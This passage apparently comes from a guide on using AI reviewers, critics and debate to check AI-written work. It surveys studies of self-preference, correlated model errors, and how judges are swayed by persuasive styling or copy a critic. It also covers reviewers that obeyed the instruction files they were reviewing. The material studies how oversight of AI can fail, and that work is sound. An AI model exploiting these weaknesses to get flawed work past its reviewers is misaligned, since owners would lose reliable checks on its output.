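Because Song planted the errors, the experiment can't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. Song's fresh reviewer also saw only the finished work. Adding the original prompt gave a score of 23.8%, again not significantly different. An owner should still supply the request and the acceptance criteria, since a reviewer that doesn't know what the owner asked for can't notice that something is missing.

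OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer built on the model behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with extra training for review. The reviewer checks pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can examine before they become part of a project. By October 2025, it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

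The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests. So a reviewer that shares the implementer's model finds things that people consider worth fixing. The rate may be lower for Codex's work because the comments on it are less often right, or because the changes and the people who decide whether to act are different.

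Neither figure measures what share of defects the reviewer catches, because nobody knows how many defects remain in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that drew no comment. OpenAI also tuned the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit outweighs the reader's time and the harm of a false alarm, so the absence of a comment is weak evidence that a change is sound. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

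When GPT-5 was given only the changed lines and their immediate context, it found many important problems but raised a lot of false alarms. With the full repository and the ability to run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for review improved it further.

Trębacz and colleagues also cut the reviewer's reasoning budget and counted how many known problems it still found. With a small fraction of the budget the implementer had used, the reviewer still found a large share of them. But as the budget shrank, its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human-written code. Codex may have already fixed the defects that the shared model finds easily, leaving those that take more effort to find. The test can't confirm this because it includes only problems that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed, so it leaves out any defects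 that reviewer missed. Still, an owner who uses one model for both roles has some reason not to cut the reviewer's budget.

### Self-preference

A model that reviews its own work in a fresh session doesn't see the earlier conversation, but the work still reflects the model's style and views. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, is hard to measure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right.

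*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this problem in a medical setting by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Even the model Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias.

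Disguising the text itself can help more. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports experiments that altered details such as word choice to make it harder for a judge to tell which of two answers was its own. The judge then less often preferred its own wrong answer to another model's correct one. Some of the preference remained because the judge could still tell the answers apart by the opinions they expressed. Removing it completely would require the judge to stop relying on its own beliefs about what is correct.

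This remaining bias is the one that matters most to an owner. For example, a model that wrongly assumes 1 and True are unequal in Python will write the faulty Django guard and later accept the same guard from anyone, no matter how well the owner hides who wrote it.

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) covers 248,641 pull requests that AI agents wrote and AI reviewers examined in real projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It compares four products that both write and review code. Three of them left 58% to 65% more comments on their own work, which might seem to show the opposite of self-preference.

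| Reviewer | Average comments, own product's work | Average comments, other products' work |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

These averages give no sign that the products let their own work through without comment, but they don't show that the products review it more strictly either. The difference comes mostly from a minority of pull requests with very many comments. The researchers also did not match the two groups by size, programming language or project, so the changes that a product reviews for itself might be larger.

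A product may also run several models or share a model with another product. Most importantly, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had no record of which pull requests were defective. A reviewer could comment freely on its own product's code and still overlook every defect that comes from a misunderstanding it shares with the implementer.

### A different model of equal strength

A reviewer model from another company can be as capable as the implementer, and it isn't reviewing its own work, so it can't favour the work for that reason. How many more errors it catches than the implementer would depends on how much the two models' mistakes differ.

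Counting how often two models agree doesn't answer that, because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure agreement beyond chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models would give the same answer if they were as accurate as the models being compared. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so their chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree no more often than independent ones would. The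 full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. The pattern also appeared between models from different families, so a reviewer from another company may still be too lenient if it resembles the implementer. These are correlations, because the researchers could not make a model less similar to its judge and see whether its scores fell.

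They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to agree if both are accurate overall. Models that share a developer or architecture, or are similar in size, also tend to agree more.

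Recent models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they err on exactly the same cases. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

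In a larger group of six leading models, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. When Hossain and colleagues paired a leading model with a small open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the correlation was only 0.07.

Some of the overlap in strong models' errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, since when a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong. Choosing between two answers is also a different task from finding a defect in a patch. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a more direct experiment that would plant known defects in pull requests and compare reviewers that share the implementer's model with reviewers that do not. Without such results, an owner shouldn't assume that a reviewer will catch the implementer's mistakes just because its model comes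 from a different company. A strong model in a fresh session, with access to the repository and the tests, is a reasonable first reviewer even if it is the same model as the implementer.

### Several reviewers

Shared errors also limit what a second reviewer can add. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects, and the owner investigates whenever either of them rejects the work. A defect then gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of defects. If the misses have a correlation r, and p is the share that each reviewer misses, the share that both miss is

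p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%, three times the 4% for independent reviewers. The table shows the results for other correlations, including the 0.07 and 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured on their task.

| Correlation between misses | Defects that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
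| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.07 | 5% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 0.56 | 13% | 35% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A weaker model can therefore be the better second reviewer. Suppose it misses 35% of defects, but its misses have a correlation of only 0.07 with the first reviewer's. When the miss rates p and q differ, the formula becomes pq + r × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). The pair then misses about 8% of defects, compared with 12% for two stronger reviewers whose misses have a correlation of 0.5.

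Adding a second reviewer also means more acceptable work gets rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable work and their errors are independent, at least one of them will reject 19% of it. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that falls to 14.5%. With a weaker second reviewer, the share would probably be higher. Before paying for a second reviewer, an owner can run both on past work with known defects, then count how many defects only the second catches and how much good work it rejects. It makes sense to try a cheaper model as well as another company's best model.

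With three or more reviewers, an owner might be tempted to follow the majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. To estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth, Kohli used the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

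where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of questions, r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of extra judges would raise the figure above about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the main set, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best model beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. When all nine judges agreed on an item in the main set, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed.

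*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* gives a similar result for legal questions.

In this 2026 benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In both studies, the comparison with the best model depends partly on hindsight, since an owner may not know in advance which model is best.

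At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but the majority often outvoted the correct answer. An owner can learn more from a lone dissent by checking its reason than by counting it as one vote. If one reviewer in five objects that the Django guard accepts the integer 1, someone can test that with a single line of Python, and the result settles the point regardless of the other four verdicts.

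## Adding a critic or a debate

An owner who wants reasons to check, not just more votes, can add a critic, an AI that argues for or against the work to help whoever judges it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the task was to write a Python function that opens files only from the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path started with the directory's name. The critic objected that a user could get around this with a similarly named directory. A reviewer can test that objection by trying to open a file in `/safedir2`.

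There are three common ways to present work to a reviewer. In the simplest, the reviewer sees only the request and the work. In consultancy, it also reads the implementer's argument for the work. In debate, it hears from a critic too, which may agree with the implementer or object. (In the original form of debate, the two sides always disagree.)

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. Most people who use an AI agent are in this position. The agent's closing summary is in effect an argument for its own patch, even if nobody asked it to persuade. The paper also cites experiments with human consultants in which many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

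### From debate to critics

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a less capable human picks the winner. As Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) explain in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the hope was that each debater's best strategy would be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. This depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

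In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques, which helped people find flaws in summaries. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that they also found larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise. A more capable critic may therefore be of little extra help when the implementer is equally capable.

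McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family with extra training as a critic. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings. Since the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had caught it.

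CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing the code themselves. On code with ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also raised more false alarms than people did, by complaining about trivial points or describing bugs that didn't exist.

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to identify the real bug, but also more likely to report a false one. McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that lets the user choose the balance between the two. For each piece of code, it generates 28 candidate critiques and scores them with a model that predicts the contractors' ratings, adding a bonus for each passage a critique comments on. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which cover more of the serious problems but raise more false alarms. The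 researchers did not know which balance was best.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique, and could delete or edit its comments, caught about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor lowered the rating as much for only 6% of the answers rated flawless, but that figure includes answers CriticGPT hadn't flagged. CriticGPT therefore found real problems that a person had missed, but most of the answers it flagged did not deserve a much lower rating.

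Kenton and colleagues studied AI reviewers instead of people. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before four reviewers, three of them weaker models, on nine sets of two-answer questions. Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every set. However, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy easy to beat.

The researchers found mixed results when they compared debate with a reviewer answering alone. When the debaters had an article that the reviewer could not see, debate helped every reviewer except the weakest, though giving the reviewer the article worked better still. When everyone had the same information, debate helped little or not at all, and the weakest reviewer did better without it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) cites earlier work in which debate brought non-experts to as much as 88% accuracy on reading comprehension.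 An owner who can show the reviewer the whole repository should not expect a similar gain, because much of the benefit in such experiments may come from debaters sharing evidence that the reviewer cannot see.

Kenton and colleagues also tried a version closer to an owner's situation, in which the AI argued for the answer it would have given. When the AI argued alone, as a consultant, reviewers were equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, reviewers were much better at recognising wrong answers and slightly worse at recognising right ones.

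### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose its side. In their experiments, the implementer proposes a solution and argues for it, and the critic, which runs on the same model, either agrees or disagrees. A weaker model acts as the reviewer and labels the solution correct or incorrect.

The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning whose answers are exact grids. A solution was right if it passed hidden tests or matched the correct grid. The reviewer saw the full problem and solution, so the critic could help only by checking them better.

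The researchers scored the reviewers by macro-F1, which prevents a reviewer from scoring well by giving the same verdict every time. For each of the two labels, F1 is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false uses + misses)

A hit is a case that rightly gets the label, a false use is one that wrongly gets it, and a miss is one that should have got it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A reviewer that accepts everything is right 70% of the time, but its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A reviewer that accepts 60 of the correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 incorrect ones is right 80% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

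The table shows the change in macro-F1, in hundredths, from consultancy to debate. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts for which the reviewer had worked through the solution itself, based on a structured review of transcripts.

| Implementer and critic | Reviewer | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
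| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in three pairs, and the small changes in the other two could be due to chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the reviewer had a simpler prompt, and Elasky and colleagues treat that figure as the more reliable estimate. With that estimate, the gains in the three pairs range from about 7 to 16 points.

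In those pairs, the reviewers accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions than under consultancy, and they rejected about the same share of correct ones.

Part of this improvement came from undoing the effect of the implementer's argument, which had made reviewers more willing to accept any solution. The critic's effect varied by model when measured against a reviewer that saw only the solution. Qwen3.5-35B's acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 35 percentage points once it saw the critic's opening view. Claude Opus 4.5 had been too strict, and with the critic its acceptance rate rose by 33 points for correct solutions but also by 8.5 points for wrong ones.

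Letting the two sides answer each other made little difference. In the three pairs that benefited, reviewers gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw the full debate or only the critic's opening view. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. For a single verdict, an owner can ask for one critique and skip the rebuttals.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

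Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairs to two conditions. The critic must be better than the reviewer at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the reviewer must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them on trust.

The two pairs that showed no gain met neither condition. The critic classified solutions about as well as the reviewer did alone, so it could add little. The reviewers, especially gpt-oss-20B, also checked less themselves once they had the critic's assessment.

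The pairs that gained from adding a critic differed from those that didn't in how far the critic outperformed the reviewer. Every model was better at judging solutions than at producing them, including those in the pairs without a gain, so this ability alone was not enough.

The evidence is weaker for the second condition than for the first. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in two, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. In the successful pairs, the reviewers' macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a reviewer that always copied the critic's verdict would have scored about as well.

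An owner who can use the critic's model as the reviewer should try that before adding a critic. On the code problems, Qwen3.5-35B had a macro-F1 of 0.66 when it saw only the solution, while Qwen3.5-122B, the critic's model, scored 0.80 in the same role. With the critic's opening view, both scored about 0.85. Switching to the stronger reviewer therefore provided most of the improvement without a critic.

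The second condition is essential for an owner who keeps a weaker reviewer because they trust it more. If that reviewer only repeats the critic's claims, the critic, which the owner does not trust, is making the decision.

### A test before adopting a critic

The two conditions suggest a test that an owner can run on past work of known quality, including both acceptable and defective cases.

1. Have the reviewer judge each case alone.
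2. Have the critic judge the same cases alone. If it is no better than the reviewer, don't add it. If it is much better, consider making it the reviewer.
3. Give the reviewer the critic's opening view and have it judge the cases again. Compare defect catch and over-rejection with the results from step 1.
4. Read a sample of the verdicts and count how often the reviewer traced the code, ran something or tried the critic's example. Add some objections that are known to be false and see whether the reviewer rejects good work because of them.

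The false objections in step 4 go beyond what Elasky and colleagues did. They help show whether a reviewer checks the critic's objections or just copies them, because both kinds of reviewer give the same verdict when the critic is right.

The owner should run the test with the prompts they plan to use. The study's original prompt included instructions for the reviewer to be suspicious of the implementer's defence and to look for a specific failing input. Removing these instructions improved Qwen3.5-35B's verdicts under consultancy but made gpt-oss-20B's verdicts worse when it was given only the solution.

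The labels on the past work also have to be right. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tasks, reviewers accepted 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to flaws in the benchmark. In one task, the description implied a series of ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote code that followed the description, and the reviewer accepted it, but it failed the test. An owner using labels like these could blame the critic for errors in the tests.

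Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis. The study could also have missed gains of less than 3 to 5 points in the two unsuccessful pairs. Two of the three clear gains came from puzzles, and contest problems are much smaller than changes to a real repository.

All the main results come from tasks with a definite right answer, so they don't show that a critic would help with a research report or an analysis. Some trial debates on maths problems also give reason for caution. In one, the implementer argued for a wrong answer of 300 to a problem about giving candy to 25 students, and the critic called the derivation "logically sound".

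In the main experiments too, the critics erred mostly by agreeing with wrong solutions. CriticGPT's problem was inventing objections, perhaps because its job was to point out errors, while these critics were free to agree. When a critic is free to agree, its agreement is weak evidence that the work is sound, particularly if it makes the same errors as the implementer.

### People as judges

An owner who reads the arguments personally faces a different problem, because people tend to look for support for what they already believe. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation Bias*, 2026) gave 106 freelancers questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

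The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Half the participants also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4, but it did not help. After twenty minutes of checking per question, the two groups answered 73% and 74% of the questions correctly, no better than the 75% they would have got by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

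Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the chats in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered wrongly. Many may have answered on their own when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but it doesn't let people catch the model's errors on questions they know nothing about.

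Debate seems to help people somewhat more than consultancy does. In Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

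Accuracy after debate was still only about eight points better than guessing. Some of the rise may also reflect people becoming unsure of a wrong belief without recognising the right one. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, so confidence was some guide to who had understood the arguments.

Results for AI judges in the same study were mixed. When the researchers gave the judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. An owner therefore can't assume that a setup that helps human judges will also help an AI reviewer, or the reverse.

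A debater can also persuade people through style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and decide who was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early claim that might anchor the reader's judgment, without changing the evidence in the story.

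These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show an effect for any one technique. The researchers told the debaters to use these techniques and kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges. The result shows that people are susceptible to such arguments, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary critic would make them.

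Only 30% of the participants who read an altered debate identified the altered side. Those who did were less likely to choose that side (48%) than those who didn't (63%). Participants were also right more often when the side with the correct suspect spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). But there were only four stories, and each always had the same speaking order, so this difference may come from the stories themselves.

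Among participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is a correlation, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether directing people to such evidence would help. Still, it is a reason to ask a critic for evidence the owner can examine, such as a file in `/safedir2` that the function wrongly opens, rather than its most persuasive case.

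## What AI reviewers find and what they miss

AI reviewers often notice different problems from human reviewers, and a reviewer can only give the owner evidence of the problems it notices. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can nevertheless replace human inspection. It cites research in which agents found the same categories of defect as people, such as correctness errors and security weaknesses, and points out that an agent can consider a file's history, tests and documentation all at once. But an agent can find some defects in every category and still miss most of them, and some questions about a piece of work are not about defects.

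### Instructions for coding agents

Many software projects contain a text file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells AI agents how to work there. It may list the commands to run, the conventions to follow and the files to leave alone. A mistake in it can affect everything an agent later does in the project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied 2,870 pull requests that changed such files in 2,246 popular GitHub projects.

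One study sorted comments from human and AI reviewers into 16 kinds of concern, without telling the sorters which comments came from AI. Human reviewers said that something was missing in 24.6% of their comments, compared with 5.4% for AI reviewers. Spelling and formatting made up 19.0% of the AI comments and 2.8% of the human ones.

An AI reviewer might find more if asked for a thorough review, so the researchers built a benchmark from the human comments. Two people checked each comment against the project, the discussion and any later change by the author. They dropped 25 wrong comments, leaving 1,962 valid concerns. The researchers could restore the project to its state at the time of the review for 1,912 of these. Three AI products reviewed the changes with access to the full repository. A concern counted as recovered only if human judges could quote a passage from the AI's review that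 raised the same point.

Codex, running GPT-5.5, recovered 1.3% of the concerns. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, recovered 3.2%, and OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, recovered 3.9%. Together they recovered only 6.9%. The table shows how many concerns each product recovered for several kinds of concern.

| The human reviewer's objection | Concerns | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
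| Something the agent needs is missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| The content is trivial | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A command or link does not work | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| The rule should not exist | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The content is out of date | 69 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| It mentions something that never existed | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, a reviewer of the video-calling software Jitsi Meet objected that a passage was useless because it only listed the project's dependencies. A reviewer of PrivateBin, a program for sharing text, noticed that the file mentioned a `public` directory the project did not have.

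Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to the lack of any automatic check for whether an instruction is true, necessary and current. Measuring how well agents perform a set of tasks with the file in place would not show whether one particular edit was sound. Their explanation is convincing for the Jitsi comment, because whether a rule is worth having depends on what the maintainers want. It is also fairly convincing for missing content, because a reviewer can notice a gap only if it knows what an agent is likely to get wrong in that project.

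That explains the other misses less well. Anyone with the repository can check whether a directory exists, yet the three products missed all 38 references to things that never existed. In one case, OpenCode praised a file's description of the folder structure, which referred to a nonexistent directory. The products also recovered at most 7% of the complaints about broken commands and links. A program can look up every path and try many of the commands, so an owner shouldn't leave these checks to an AI's judgment.

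Another possible cause is that coding agents automatically load a project's instruction file. In several cases, the reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to assess. An owner can try to prevent this by giving the reviewer the new file only as text to examine. The risk is also a reason to limit who may change the file.

### How the benchmark affects the figure

The benchmark counts only how many of the concerns raised by people an AI reviewer also finds, so a valid objection that no human had raised did not improve its score. Yang and colleagues did not measure how many of the products' other comments were valid, so they don't claim that the reviews were worthless. They also ran each product only once. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were dismissals of under 600 characters, so asking for more effort in the prompt might have raised its score.

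Many of the missed concerns were substantive. Among concerns whose outcome the researchers knew, authors had acted on 71% of those that all three products missed, compared with 55% of those the AI caught.

AI reviewers do better on code. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into executable tests. A coding agent then revised the code according to an AI's review, and the tests showed whether the revision had fixed the problem. The AI reviewers identified about 40% of the problems, but according to Yang and colleagues, that figure combines the results of four tools, and single tools found 20% to 32%. The benchmark included only concerns that a test could settle, so it left out objections such as "this rule should not exist". The two results therefore differ in the kinds of questions asked as well as in the type of file.

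Neither figure measures how many of the concerns a second human would have raised, but a study of scientific papers gives some idea.

### Reviews of scientific papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge every criticism on its merits, whether a person or an AI had made it, instead of treating human reviews as the correct answers. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most from *Nature Communications* and the rest from *Nature* and related journals.

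The human criticisms came from the journals' published reviews. The AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which reviewed the same version of each paper as the human reviewers. The models could open supplementary files and source code, run commands and search the web, but could not reach the publisher's site.

The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if the rating was above 0, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. In the table, a criticism is good on all three counts if it is correct, is rated 2 for significance and has enough evidence.

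| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. On all three measures combined, GPT-5.2 did better than the best human. The other two AI reviewers also did slightly better, but their leads could be due to chance.

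These percentages probably overstate how well the AI reviewers did compared with people. Kim and colleagues limited each AI to five criticisms per paper but set no limit for people, one of whom made 72. A reviewer limited to five can keep its strongest points, while a person who also lists every typo lowers their own average, though Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter standard for the AI. In total, the best humans' criticisms received 544 ratings that were good on all three counts, and GPT-5.2's received 259. The ratings are also somewhat subjective. When two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time but on its significance only 60%.

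About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct. A benchmark like Yang and colleagues' would give no credit for them.

A second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, and a single AI reviewer raised 27.1%, so a fair target for a reviewer of instruction files may be closer to 26% than 100%. The comparison is loose because the two studies cover different kinds of work and matched comments in different ways, but 1.3% to 3.9% is low even against that target.

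The AI reviewers also repeated each other more than people did. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers and found that about 21% of the AI pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% of the human pairs. This overlap, like the shared errors, means that an owner who already has one AI review will usually learn more from a person than from a second AI.

### Strengths and weaknesses on papers

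The scientists could also comment freely on the reviews, and they most often praised the checks of statistics and methods (45 comments). For example, the AI reviewers noticed when authors had treated related measurements as independent or had not set data aside for validation.

Another 28 comments praised the AI reviewers for reading the source code. Reviewing a paper that used neural networks to model quantum systems, GPT-5.2 compared an equation with the written algorithm and the released code. It found that a reader could not tell which version of the method the authors had used. The scientist assessing this review was impressed and admitted to rarely reading the code because it takes so long.

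The most common complaint, in 54 comments, was that the AI did not know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist replied that such material stays inside CERN, the laboratory where the experiment took place, and that nobody expects authors to release it. An owner needs to know whether an objection like this applies to one piece of work or to the whole field, and a reviewer that doesn't know the field's norms can't tell them. An outsider might still agree with GPT-5.2, since a field can have bad habits.

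In 46 comments, scientists called the AI's demands too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper. In 37, they said the AI had reported that something was missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper described a correction for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the agent summarising what it has read when it runs out of space, which loses details it needs later.

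The AI reviewers of instruction files rarely noticed real gaps, while those reading papers reported gaps that weren't there. An owner can catch a false report fairly easily by searching the files for the supposedly missing item. A gap that nobody reports is harder to find, which is another reason to write the acceptance criteria before the work begins.

Some gaps in an AI review may come more from the reviewer's instructions than from the model's ability. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) compared AI and human comments on 20 computer architecture papers. The AI recovered most of the human comments but also raised many non-issues. It missed 111 human comments, of which only 6 were about major problems. For 92 of the 111, none of the AI reviewers on the draft covered the comment's angle.

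Allowing more criticisms also helped a reviewer using GPT-5.4 in a later test by Kim and colleagues. It recovered 27% of the good human criticisms when it could make five criticisms, and 42% when it could make fifteen. The share of its own criticisms that were good did not fall, although an AI made these judgments.

### Comments on code

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers asked questions about the code, which AI reviewers rarely did. The study covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. More than 95% of the AI comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect. People did this too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" The figure was 17% for code written by AI agents. Another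 4% to 6% of human comments shared knowledge, for example by pointing to an existing file as a model.

Some comments suggested replacement code. Code authors adopted 56.5% of these suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI. The difference was almost as large for suggestions that fixed defects (53.7% and 16.7%), so it isn't just because AI comments on less important matters.

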